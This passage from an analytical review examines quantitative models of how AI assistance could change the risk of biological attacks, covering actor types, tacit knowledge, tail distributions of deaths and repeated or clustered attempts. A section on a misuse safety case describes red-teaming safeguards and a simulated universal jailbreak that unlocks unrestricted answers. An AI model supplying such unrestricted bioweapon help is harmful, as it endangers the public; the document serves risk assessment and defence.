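Chan and colleagues recommend modelling uplift separately for lone actors, organised groups, insiders and states. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their limited expertise still holds them back in physical work. Organised groups can turn the same information into more practical ability because their members pool skills and equipment. A University of Cambridge article on AI-enabled biological threats includes "absorptive capacity", the ability to take in new knowledge and use it, among the factors that determine how useful AI is to an actor.

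The least skilled people don't necessarily gain the most. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Specialists are more likely to gain speed and breadth than basic skills.

A small relative uplift can still matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1,000 attempts by amateurs succeed 0.1% of the time without AI and 1% with it, while 10 attempts by well-resourced groups succeed 40% of the time without AI and 50% with it. AI makes the amateurs 10 times as likely to succeed and the groups only 1.25 times as likely, which adds nine successes by amateurs and one by a group. But if a group's success does 10 times as much harm as an amateur's, the groups account for slightly more than half of the added harm, and a trial with novices would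 not detect their share.

Success rates may also be the wrong measure for the strongest actors. Righetti's classification of attackers runs from individuals with budgets of $10,000 to $1 million up to world-class teams with as much as $10 billion. A world-class team might use AI to finish sooner or to attempt something it couldn't do before, and neither benefit would raise its success rate on tasks it could already do. Chan and colleagues expect modest improvements to matter most where an actor can combine them with specialist staff, private data, automation and advanced facilities.

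The number of attempts also has to be estimated differently for states. There are only about 200 governments, and each decides as a matter of policy whether to have a weapons programme, so a rate per million people is not much use. Cross and Carus (2025) consider how much technology matters to such decisions compared with military utility and bureaucratic factors. AI that makes biological weapons easier to develop may not sway a government that sees no military use for them, and a government that wants them for strategic reasons might start a programme without AI.

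Chan and colleagues warn that insiders, meaning people with authorised access to dangerous materials or facilities, can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring, which makes safeguards built into an AI model less effective. Insiders may also have little need for the model, in which case the risk depends mostly on their motive and access. Righetti's PhD group combines people who already have suitable access with people who would have to set up their own laboratory. The twofold uplift estimated for this group may therefore be too high for insiders and too low for other PhDs.

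### Is tacit knowledge the main barrier?

The largest increases in the model depend on how much AI can help people without a PhD, and specialists disagree about that. Righetti asked six specialists to review his model and to assume, as he did, that AI had passed the hypothetical tests. Their median estimate was that the number of people able to carry out the attack would rise from 75,000 to 350,000. That is less than a fivefold increase, while Righetti estimated an elevenfold increase.

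Much of the disagreement in the wider literature is about tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and can't fully put into words. If making biological weapons depends on it, a chatbot that explains what to do may not make a novice much more capable.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, is the best-known defender of this view. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she used the history of the US and Soviet programmes to argue that information and expertise do not guarantee success. She applies the argument to AI in a later article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. In one of her examples, a Soviet production plant took five years to produce a weapon, even though the institute that designed it had supplied detailed instructions and samples. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge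 until the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site then took another three years.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that tacit knowledge is more than a collection of unwritten laboratory tips. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not know what they are doing right. Some exists only within a team and tends to disappear when the team separates, and some is part of how an organisation works. A lone attacker lacks the kinds that depend on other people. AI-generated instructions are still explicit knowledge, and a novice may be unable to recognise the errors in them. She also argues that new tools require new expertise, according to a podcast summary from George Mason University (2024).

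She also criticises assessments that stop once an individual or small group has designed an agent, because later stages require different skills and somebody has to make all the stages work together. Righetti includes a parameter for real-world obstacles, but if she is right, his success rate of about a third for people without PhDs is probably too high.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND analysis, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for a 2011 attack without formal expertise in the chemistry. They also cite past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses, as evidence that text can convey such work. From these examples they derive "elements of success" that a language model can describe in words.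 They then conversed with three AI models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for a laboratory task involving a known virus.

Brent and McKelvey put the claim more strongly in their June 2025 version, calling it a mistake to assume that biological weapons require tacit knowledge at all. Their evidence better supports the milder claim that people overstate its importance. The Norwegian case shows that one determined person could teach himself a difficult technical task, but not how many others tried and failed. It also involved explosives, which, unlike pathogens, don't have to be kept alive. The conversations test only whether the instructions were accurate, and an inexperienced person might still be unable to follow them. Chan and colleagues conclude from controlled laboratory studies that tacit knowledge remains a substantial barrier.

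The historical evidence for the opposing view also has limits. The Soviet cases involved industrial production, so they are less informative about a scenario with fewer stages. Righetti also notes that many arguments about tacit knowledge rely on examples from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory protocols have since become simpler and training materials easier to find. Some of his interviewees said new students need months to carry out a protocol even under supervision, while others stressed how much people vary in talent.

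That variation matters a great deal in a population of 20 million. Even if a lack of tacit knowledge would stop 99% of these STEM graduates, 200,000 could still overcome that barrier. A risk model therefore requires estimates of what share of people would succeed and how much AI would change that share. These can't be derived from a history of troubled state programmes or from a single successful bomb-maker.

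Righetti's model can still represent this dispute. Suppose that tacit knowledge prevents AI from helping anyone without a PhD and no additional people try, but AI still doubles PhDs' chance of success in the laboratory. The annual chance of a capable attempt then rises from 0.87% to only about 1.5%, compared with 6.9% in his full scenario.

If Brent and McKelvey are right that written instructions are enough, some novices should already be able to succeed with published sources, as the Norwegian did with explosives before chatbots existed. The baseline would then be higher than Righetti assumes. If 10% of STEM graduates could already succeed and AI raised that to 20%, their relative uplift in the laboratory would be a factor of 2 instead of 11, though the absolute uplift would still be 10 percentage points. Anyone arguing for a large relative uplift has to explain what AI provides that existing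 text does not, such as answers to a user's particular problems or material gathered from scattered sources.

### What past attacks can establish

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. Several of its attempts to make biological weapons failed before it turned to a chemical weapon, which it used to kill 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five people. The suspected sender, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher.

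Aum had money, members and a willingness to kill many people, but still failed with biological weapons, which is evidence that resources don't substitute for skill. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument quite well, though Righetti reports another reading, that Aum might have got further with biological weapons if modern biology had been more accessible at the time. The 2001 anthrax letters suggest that an insider can already have the skill, in which case whether they attack depends on motive. An AI system might have helped Aum considerably but would hardly have helped Ivins, if he was responsible for the letters.

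Neither case involved an untrained individual, but novices could still pose a threat. On Righetti's baseline values, people without PhDs make a capable attempt about once every 380 years, so the chance of seeing none in 30 years would be 92%.

With so few cases, the rate of attacks is also very uncertain. If attacks happen independently at a constant rate, two in 30 years is consistent, at 95% confidence, with anything from one every 4 years to one every 124 years. Separating the cases by type of actor leaves one for organised groups and one for insiders, and the range for each becomes one every 5 years to about one every 1,200 years. Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because terrorism comes in waves rather than at a constant rate.

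Analysts also have to decide which cases to count. One database that Righetti used lists 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. A researcher who compiled a separate set of cases for him found only about two STEM graduates who might have switched to an agent capable of causing an epidemic. Righetti based his estimate of 0.01 attempts per million STEM graduates per year on those two cases, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 0.001 to 0.04. His chosen value of 0.03 also depends heavily on how relevant presidential assassination attempts are as a comparison.

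Neither Aum nor the anthrax letters would count as an event in his model, because Aum was too large a group and the letters killed too few people. The historical record therefore contains no known successes for his scenario. At 95% confidence, zero events in 30 years rules out only rates above about one every 10 years, and his baseline of one every 670 years is far below that limit.

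## How does the assumed scale of an attack change the estimate?

An annual probability of attack means little unless the reader knows the outcome threshold, which is the number of deaths or amount of damage above which a model counts an event. Estimates with different thresholds can't be compared directly, even if they describe the same attackers and the same AI system.

### Estimates with different thresholds

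Righetti's threshold is 10,000 deaths. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute memo on a survey that Righetti also drew on, counts human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey that counts outbreaks with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The damage criterion probably adds few events, because Righetti estimates that a pandemic does about $570,000 of economic damage per death, so an outbreak would have killed about 1.75 million people before the damage reached $1 trillion.

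The median expert in the first survey put the annual risk at 0.3%, twice Righetti's baseline of 0.15%. Righetti calls the two figures close and suggests that laboratory accidents, which only the survey counts, explain part of the gap. But the survey's threshold is ten times as high as his, which should make its figure lower, so the underlying disagreement is larger than the twofold gap.

Changing the threshold can even reverse which of two groups gives the higher estimate. In 2022 the Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of them specialists in biological risk. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the median specialist expected two attacks by non-state actors that killed at least 1,000 people by 2050, while the median superforecaster expected one. For attacks that killed at least 100,000, the medians were 0 for the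 specialists and 0.038 for the superforecasters. The specialists again gave the higher estimate for the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period, at 10% compared with the superforecasters' 4%.

The last question also covered accidents and state actors, and a median of zero does not mean every specialist ruled such attacks out. Still, Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes.

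The estimate also depends on how deaths are counted. One of Righetti's main sources puts COVID-19 deaths at 2.5 million because it counts only recorded deaths over the first 72 weeks. Excess deaths over three years were about 20 million.

### The chance of an epidemic and the deaths it causes

Righetti puts the chance that a release causes an epidemic at 20%, with a range of 10% to 40%. Survey answers on one of the judgements behind this figure fell into two clusters. He thought some respondents had misunderstood the question, and he gave the survey little weight.

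When opinion splits like this, the average can be a figure that hardly anyone believes. It is still the right figure to use for a single release. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0% or 40%, for example, should use 20%. But evidence that settled the question would then move the estimate to 0% or 40% instead of narrowing the range around 20%. Righetti also applies 20% to every type of attacker, whereas the median expert and the median superforecaster among his reviewers thought the figure should vary by type.

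He bases his estimate of 2.5 million deaths (range 100,000 to 10 million) on natural epidemics. He accepts that attackers might choose the easiest option over the deadliest, but argues that people trying to cause harm are less likely to cause the mildest epidemics.

He compared three historical studies with the forecasting survey. One study covered only 20th-century influenza pandemics and gave an average of about 20 million deaths per event. Most of the other sources implied averages between 1 million and 4.5 million. When he excluded events with more than 100 million deaths, those averages fell to between 400,000 and 1.1 million, so more than half of the average seems to come from a small chance of epidemics that large.

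### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail when very large values are rare, but not rare enough to ignore when calculating the average. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows the normal bell curve, is a common example. If its 90% interval runs from $a$ to $b$, then

$$\text{median} = \sqrt{ab}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln(b/a)}{2 \times 1.645}, \qquad \text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

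where $\sigma$ measures the spread. For Righetti's range of 100,000 to 10 million, the median is 1 million, $\sigma$ is 1.4 and the mean is about 2.7 million. Only about a quarter of epidemics would be deadlier than the mean.

| Deaths in the epidemic | Share of epidemics | Share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 million | 50% | 8% |
| 1 to 10 million | 45% | 52% |
| 10 to 100 million | 5% | 37% |
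| Over 100 million | 0.05% | 3% |

With this distribution, raising the threshold from 10,000 to 1 million deaths would halve the number of epidemics that count but remove only 8% of the expected deaths. The threshold therefore affects estimates of probability much more than estimates of expected deaths.

Righetti used an example to warn his reviewers about tail outcomes: a 50% chance of 10,000 deaths, a 40% chance of 100,000 and a 10% chance of 10 million. He puts the mean at 1.4 million, with two-thirds of it from the worst case. The correct mean is about 1.05 million, with 96% from the worst case, which strengthens his point.

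His report is not entirely clear about which distribution it uses for deaths. He writes that epidemics follow a Pareto distribution, a kind of power law, with a faster decline above about 1 million deaths. But the numbers look more like a lognormal, which was the default in the version of the model that the reviewers used. The lognormal's mean of 2.7 million deaths is close to his central value of 2.5 million.

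This lognormal roughly matches the averages in the historical sources but has a thinner tail. Epidemics with more than 100 million deaths contribute 3% of its mean, compared with more than half in the sources. The forecasters Righetti surveyed lend the thinner tail some support, since they thought human-caused epidemics on that scale were far less likely than the historical record implies. Righetti suggests that epidemics that large may be much harder to cause on purpose.

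Statisticians disagree about how heavy the tail of the distribution of pandemic deaths is. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) analyzed 2,500 years of data and found an extremely heavy tail. Under a power law, the chance of exceeding a size $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, and if $\alpha$ is below 1 the mean is infinite. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) explains that, in practice, the average of the recorded events then keeps growing as the records get longer. A reply, *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), fitted a lognormal to the same data and found that its curve was very close to the power law's. The power law gives the most extreme events a higher probability and, unlike the lognormal, has an infinite mean.

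The world's population limits how many people an epidemic can kill, so a modeller can cap the power law, but the mean then depends on the cap. Suppose that epidemic deaths above 10,000 follow a power law with $\alpha = 0.62$. *Moments of undersampled distributions* reports this published estimate and the criticism it has drawn. The mean is about 210,000 deaths with a cap of 10 million, 530,000 with a cap of 100 million, 1.3 million with a cap of 1 billion, and 2.8 million with a cap of 8 billion.

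With the highest cap, the power law has almost the same mean as Righetti's lognormal, but it describes a very different world. The table gives the chance that an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths goes on to pass each higher threshold:

| Distribution | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal with Righetti's range | 95% | 50% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Power law with $\alpha = 0.62$ | 24% | 6% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

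Converting the Forecasting Research Institute's estimate to Righetti's threshold gives different results depending on the assumed distribution of deaths. A 0.3% chance of more than 100,000 deaths corresponds to about a 0.32% chance of more than 10,000 under the lognormal, but about 1.25% under the power law, which is eight times Righetti's baseline.

Estimates can differ widely even when they all assume a lognormal distribution. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) used a lognormal that fits the historical record to calculate the expected final toll of an epidemic that had already killed 1 million people. The result was about 109 million deaths, which the paper calls exaggeratedly large and offers only as a mathematical exercise. The same calculation with Righetti's range gives about 5 million.

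### Wider access or a higher ceiling

Giving more people existing skills mainly affects how many attacks succeed, while extending what even the most capable people can do also affects how much harm each successful attack causes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's capability threshold that covers guidance increasing the "accessibility or severity" of bioweapon development, so either effect would cross it.

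A forecast of whether deaths will exceed a fixed number can stay the same even if AI makes attacks deadlier. If AI turned every epidemic that would have killed 1 million people into one that killed 10 million, the annual chance of more than 100,000 deaths would not change, but expected deaths from those epidemics would rise tenfold.

Righetti's main AI scenario concerns wider access, and he leaves deaths per epidemic unchanged. In a further scenario, AI also helps discover new viruses. The table compares his results with the median answers of his six expert reviewers:

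| Scenario | Righetti: chance per year | Righetti: deaths per year | Experts: chance per year | Experts: deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% | 2,000 | 0.2% | 5,000 |
| Wider access | 1.05% | 14,000 | 0.6% | 7,000 |
| Wider access and virus discovery | 1.3% | 52,000 | 0.8% | 68,000 |

In Righetti's estimate, adding virus discovery raises the chance of an epidemic by only a quarter but nearly quadruples expected deaths. The experts' median estimate of expected deaths rises almost tenfold, although their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rises only from 0.6% to 0.8%. The experts judged each outcome separately, so multiplying their medians need not give their median for expected deaths.

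The tail matters even more in this scenario. Righetti raises the central value for deaths per epidemic to 10 million and the top of the range to 100 million. A lognormal with the new range has a mean of about 29 million, two-thirds of which comes from outcomes above 100 million. Discarding those outcomes lowers the mean to just under 10 million, so his central value seems to depend on a limit on the worst case. The baseline value of 2.5 million does not seem to depend on such a limit, because cutting that distribution off at the top of its range would give a mean of 1.7 million.

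Wider access can also change the average harm, because the people who gain the capability may differ from those who already had it. One reviewer expected PhD biologists to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as STEM graduates. On Righetti's central values, AI makes capable attempts eight times as common. But if an epidemic started by a PhD kills 100 times as many people as one started by anybody else, expected deaths only double, because nearly all of them would come from PhDs, whose success rate AI doubles. An analyst who believes this should worry much less about novices than Righetti does.

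Some products could have both effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that developers are adding chat interfaces to biological design software so that people without specialist training can use it. It found little research on how much easier this makes the tools to use, and it describes the effect on overall risk as unclear, particularly for novices compared with experts.

### Is the tail just guesswork?

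An expected value is hard to estimate when it depends on events nobody has observed. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that even in a simple model, where events arrive at random and each causes a loss, an analyst can't calculate the expected loss without first specifying how the losses are distributed. For AI-assisted attacks, there are no losses from which to estimate that distribution.

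Leaving out the tail is also an assumption, and often a worse one. Cutting Righetti's distribution off at 10 million deaths treats a deadlier epidemic as impossible, although he estimates that COVID-19 killed about 20 million people. The cutoff also lowers the mean by about 1 million deaths per epidemic, or 10,000 expected deaths a year if the annual chance of an epidemic is 1%. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* argues that the risk is still finite and can be modeled despite a heavy tail, and it recommends statistical methods designed for extreme values over simple averages.

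An analyst can report the chance of exceeding several levels of harm instead of relying on a single mean. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* suggests decision-makers may prefer this. If the annual chance of an epidemic is 1% and deaths follow Righetti's lognormal distribution, the annual chance is 0.95% for more than 100,000 deaths, 0.5% for more than 1 million and 0.05% for more than 10 million. A reader who distrusts the last figure can still use the first two, though both would be much lower under the power law.

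The objection is weaker against estimates of wider access, because deaths per epidemic cancel out of the relative uplift. The relative uplift from a higher ceiling does depend on the tail. Moving from his baseline range to his virus-discovery range makes the median epidemic about 3 times as deadly. The mean rises about sixfold if he cuts both distributions off at the top of their ranges, and about elevenfold if he doesn't.

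## What changes if attacks are repeated, spread over time or combined?

The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by their average chance of success, whether or not the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success, or of several in the same year, also depends on when the attempts happen and whether they tend to succeed or fail together.

If $n$ attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^n$. The table shows what happens if AI raises $p$ from 1% to 3%:

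| Attempts | At least one success, without AI | With AI | Ratio | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 3 | 0.01 → 0.03 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 26% | 2.7 | 0.1 → 0.3 |
| 100 | 63% | 95% | 1.5 | 1 → 3 |
| 300 | 95% | 99.99% | 1.05 | 3 → 9 |

The ratio shrinks because a probability can't exceed 100%, but AI triples the expected number of successes in every row. With 300 attempts, AI hardly changes the chance of at least one success, but it adds six expected successes. An analyst who reported only that chance would miss nearly all the extra harm.

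A longer period, like more attempts, lowers the ratio between the chances of an epidemic with and without AI. Righetti's figures for the annual chance are 0.15% without AI and 1.0% with it, a ratio of 6.7. If these stayed constant for a century, the chance of at least one epidemic would be 14% without AI and 63% with it, a ratio of 4.5.

### More attempts or better ones

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* defines volume uplift as the number of attempts per year with AI divided by the number without it. In the paper's nine hacking models, volume uplift was largest for phishing and data breaches, but the number of attempts per actor was never the main source of change. The estimators cited the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure as limits on extra attempts. Most of the estimates came from language models playing the part of experts. The results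 also suggest that volume is hard to estimate. When nine human experts worked through one scenario, they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The language models' figures for quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts' figures.

Hacking is also a poor guide to how often biological attacks would be attempted. A criminal can send thousands of phishing emails with little effort, whereas a serious attempt at a biological attack takes sustained work. Volume uplift in biology would probably come from people who would not otherwise have tried, and from faster work by those who would have tried anyway.

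*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates AI's effects on attempt rate, success rate and severity separately. It judges that AI-assisted planning is "likely or probable" to raise the attempt and success rates, and that higher severity is a "realistic possibility". It also judges, with low confidence, that there is a realistic possibility of AI-enabled coordination increasing each of the three. These phrases come from a scale that UK intelligence analysts use. They express how likely an increase is, not how large it would be, so an analyst can't multiply them together as in $N \times P \times h$.

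### Trying the same stage again

An attacker who fails at one stage of the risk chain may be able to retry that stage without starting again. With one try at each of five stages, as in the earlier example, raising the success rate per try from 50% to 60% multiplies the overall chance of success by 2.5. With up to three tries at each stage, the same improvement multiplies the overall chance by only 1.4, from 51% to 72%. But the absolute uplift rises from about 5 percentage points to about 21.

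AI could also save enough time for extra tries. If it allowed a second try at every stage, with each try still succeeding 50% of the time, the overall chance of success would rise from 3% to 24%. That is a bigger gain than raising the success rate of a single try to 60%. An experiment that gave each participant one try would not detect this gain.

These figures assume that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. If half the population can complete a stage and the other half never will, retries achieve nothing. Real failures come from both bad luck and missing skill. Help with troubleshooting might matter most when skill is missing, because it could turn a permanent obstacle into one that a person can overcome by trying again.

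Retrying can also expose an attacker to arrest. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 9% chance of ending in arrest, and the attacker can otherwise try again, the chance of ever succeeding is only 10%, even with no limit on attempts. If AI tripled the success rate to 3% without affecting arrests, that chance would rise to 25%. The risk of arrest therefore limits how much an attacker can gain from persistence, with or without AI.

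### When attempts succeed or fail together

Many attempts may depend on one shared condition, such as whether a defence that every attacker faces is working. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the defence has failed, in which case each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and that no attempt can succeed otherwise. The average success rate is still 1%. AI can triple it by making the defence more likely to fail, or by making attempts more likely to succeed once it has failed. For 100 attempts, the results are:

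| How the attempts are related | At least one success, without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | 95% | 1.5 |
| Shared defence; AI raises its chance of failure to 30% | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| Shared defence; AI raises success after a failure to 30% | 10% | 10% | 1 |

All three rows have one expected success without AI and three with it. In the last row, AI leaves the chance of any success unchanged, but if the defence fails there will be about 30 successes instead of 10. A trial that measured the average rise from 1% to 3% could not distinguish between these situations.

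*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* accounts for a known common cause, such as an attacker's skill, by adding it as a separate factor that influences several steps. For causes the modeller can't identify, it suggests copulas, functions that control how strongly quantities vary together without changing the distribution of each one. SaferAI left copulas out of its hacking models to keep them simple.

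### A model that includes time

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, put time at the centre of their uplift model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. Theirs concerns a hypothetical AI assistant and novices with less than $30,000, and it counts an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. The annual risk is

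$$R = a \times D \times \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

where $a$ is the expected number of attempts per year, $D$ is the expected damage from each success, $p(t)$ is the chance of success after spending time $t$, and $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to keep going. The integral is an average success rate, weighted by persistence. The model's result is an absolute uplift.

Experts estimate $a$, $D$, $f(t)$ and the success curve for people without an assistant. Tests of dangerous capabilities help estimate the curve for an assistant without safeguards and the rate at which a novice would make harmful requests. A red team, a group that tries to get past the safeguards, then measures how much the safeguards delay an attacker. The model adds this delay to the curve, so a person needs longer to reach the same chance of success.

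An invented example shows how the calculation works. Here the safeguards make everything that involves the assistant take three times as long:

| Time a novice will spend | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 5% | 15% | 6% |
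| Weighted average | | 0.8% | 3.6% | 0.9% |

With 10 attempts a year, the assistant adds 0.28 expected successes a year without safeguards and 0.01 with them. The safeguards work mainly by making people give up, so the result depends heavily on how many novices would persist for a year.

Clymer and colleagues assume that a fixed number of independent attempts occur each year, spread evenly over time. They accept that some of their assumptions are false but think that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This is hard to do for the number of attempts because the same $a$ appears in the calculations with and without the assistant, which makes the volume uplift exactly 1. Raising $a$ from 10 to 15 in both calculations would increase the uplift in the example only from 0.01 to 0.015. If the assistant instead persuaded five more people to try, there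 would be 10 attempts without it and 15 with it, and the uplift would be 0.055.

### If attempts cluster or outlast the model

Spreading attempts evenly over the year changes expected annual damage only if the chance of success changes during the year, as it does when safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues simulate this by starting attempts at random times and then introducing a universal jailbreak, a technique that gives any user the answers an unrestricted assistant would give. Anyone partway through an attempt at that point keeps their progress and advances faster from then on.

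With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's threshold because attempts are slow. They conclude that a developer who fixes the problem within one month would be in time. But the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many attempts people make or when they make them, and news of a jailbreak might well prompt people to try.

Suppose attackers make 12 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and the safeguards fail for one month, raising the chance to 4% for attempts begun in that month. If the attempts are evenly spread, one begins during the failure, and the expected number of successes for the year is 0.15. If half of the attempts are instead begun that month in response to the failure, and the rest are evenly spread, an average of 6.5 begin during the failure. The expected number of successes then roughly doubles to about 0.32,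 even though there are still 12 attempts.

A project can also outlast the AI model that evaluators tested. For example, a person's chance of success might grow by 0.5 percentage points for each month of work with the tested model, and by 1.5 points a month with its successor. A year with the first model would then give a 6% chance, but switching after six months would give 12%. The first model's developer would report half the risk that this person poses. Withdrawing a model later would stop further gains but wouldn't undo the earlier ones.

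New AI models may also lead people who gave up to try again. Their second attempts would not be independent of their first, because they would start with what they had already learned. Clymer and colleagues' rule for a jailbreak, in which further progress depends on how far a person has got and which assistant is available, could also represent an upgrade to a new AI model. They describe their overall model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and leave threats that develop too quickly for a developer to respond as an open problem.

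### An attacker who can strike again

Most of these calculations use a single attempt as the basic unit, but an attacker who has succeeded once may still have the skill, equipment and motive to attack again. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, made this argument in a 2003 report on biodefence. According to *Expert offers plan to make federal biodefense program more coherent* (CIDRAP News, 2003), he warned that attackers could "reload" and advised planners to "defend against a campaign, not just an attack."

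If he is right, the actor is a better unit of analysis than the attempt. Let $r$ be the chance that each success by an actor leads to another by the same actor. The expected number of successes per successful actor is then $1 + r + r^2 + \dots$, or $1/(1-r)$. Suppose 100 actors each have a 1% chance of a first success without AI and a 3% chance with it. AI then raises the expected total from 1 to 3 if nobody repeats, and from 2 to 6 if $r$ is 50%. Reloading doubles the absolute uplift, from 2 to 4 successes, but leaves the relative uplift at 3.

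That result requires $r$ to be the same with and without AI. With AI, $r$ could be lower for people who succeeded only with its help and don't fully understand what they did, or higher if AI makes it easier to repeat a method that has already worked. The paper on the hacking models describes a similar effect within a single attack, where a technique that has worked once is more likely to work the next time.

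$r$ also depends on how quickly the authorities identify the attacker. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2007), a Washington think tank, expected that a bioterrorist who could attack once would be able to attack again. It noted that the United States had improved the forensics used in long criminal investigations, but these may finish too late to prevent a second attack.

The choice of unit also affects how analysts interpret past attempts. Aum Shinrikyo failed repeatedly with biological weapons, but its attempts shared the same staff and the same gaps in knowledge. They are therefore much weaker evidence about how another group would do than the same number of failures by separate groups.

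The argument has practical consequences for defence planners even without a value for $r$. CIDRAP News reports that Danzig wanted detection systems to have one set of requirements for normal times and another for the period after an attack. False alarms are a serious problem in normal times, but more tolerable when a further attack is a serious possibility. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has similarly argued for planning for more than one outbreak. A planner can use this reasoning to decide how large a reserve of staff and supplies to keep, but a risk model would still have to estimate how likely a second outbreak is.

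### Overlapping events

If epidemics start independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per year and each lasts $d$ years, the chance that one is already under way when another starts is about $\lambda d$. Overlaps therefore occur about $\lambda^2 d$ times a year, as long as epidemics are rare. Tripling the rate gives about nine times as many overlaps.

The absolute risk of overlap is so small that hardly anyone would plan for it. Righetti counts deaths over three years, so $d$ is 3 here. With his central estimates, independent epidemics would overlap about once every 150,000 years without AI and once every 3,300 years with it, a relative uplift of 44.

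A weak link between events matters much more. If one epidemic in ten were linked to a second, through the same attacker or a shared trigger, linked pairs would occur about every 6,700 years without AI and every 1,000 years with it. The relative uplift is again 6.7, because the number of linked pairs grows in proportion to the rate of epidemics and not its square. The case for worrying about overlapping attacks therefore depends almost entirely on whether the attacks are linked.

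Waves of attempts create one such link. The next table compares 10 attempts every year for ten years with 100 attempts in one of those years and none in the others. AI again raises the success rate from 1% to 3%, and the percentages in the table are averages over the ten years.

| | Steady: without AI → with AI | Ratio | Waves: without AI → with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years with at least one success | 9.6% → 26% | 2.7 | 6.3% → 9.5% | 1.5 |
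| Years with two or more | 0.4% → 3.5% | 8 | 2.6% → 8.1% | 3 |

Both patterns have the same expected number of successes, but waves produce fewer years with any success and more years with several. Waves also reduce the factor by which AI multiplies the frequency of years with several successes. A model that ignored waves would therefore underestimate that frequency and overestimate AI's relative effect on it.

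Simultaneous emergencies of any kind draw on the same hospitals, laboratories and staff, so the harm from two may not equal the sum of the harms from each. Suppose each emergency needs 100 units of response and the system can supply 150. The system could handle either one alone, but both together would leave 50 units of need unmet. If measures already in place for one also covered 60 units of the other's needs, the total would fall to 140 and the system could cope. A model that adds up separate estimates of harm can therefore produce a total that is too low or too high.

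Adding up the harms of separate attacks is less misleading when one attack alone would far exceed capacity, because most of the need would go unmet anyway. CNAS thought US hospitals were in this position in 2007. The hospitals planned for a surge of about 20% beyond capacity, while CNAS estimated that an attack would require about 1,000% of existing capacity.

### What published uplift models leave out

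The summary table for Righetti's model has no parameter for repeat attacks by the same person, for attempts that depend on each other, or for epidemics that compete for the same response. At his baseline rates, leaving out overlaps between independent attacks makes almost no difference. Leaving out repeat attacks could matter more, because absolute uplift grows with each additional successful attack.

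SaferAI's method counts attempts per actor and can estimate the chance of at least one successful incident in a year, but it treats the year as a single snapshot. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* considers alternatives that track changes over time, including concurrent events. It rejects them for now because they need many parameters that researchers have rarely observed. That is a fair reason for biology too, but the resulting estimates don't show how attacks repeat or overlap within the year.

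Anterola and colleagues add up annual expected harm across all types of attack, which assumes that the harm from each type is unaffected by the others. They also warn that this yearly total differs from the single-incident trigger in California's SB-53. Two events that each caused $600 million of damage would add up to $1.2 billion, though neither would reach the law's $1 billion damage threshold.

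## What have experiments measured, and which assumptions do they test?

An uplift trial compares how well people do on the same tasks when some are given an AI system and others are not. The trials published so far test only parts of $P$, the probability that an attempt succeeds.

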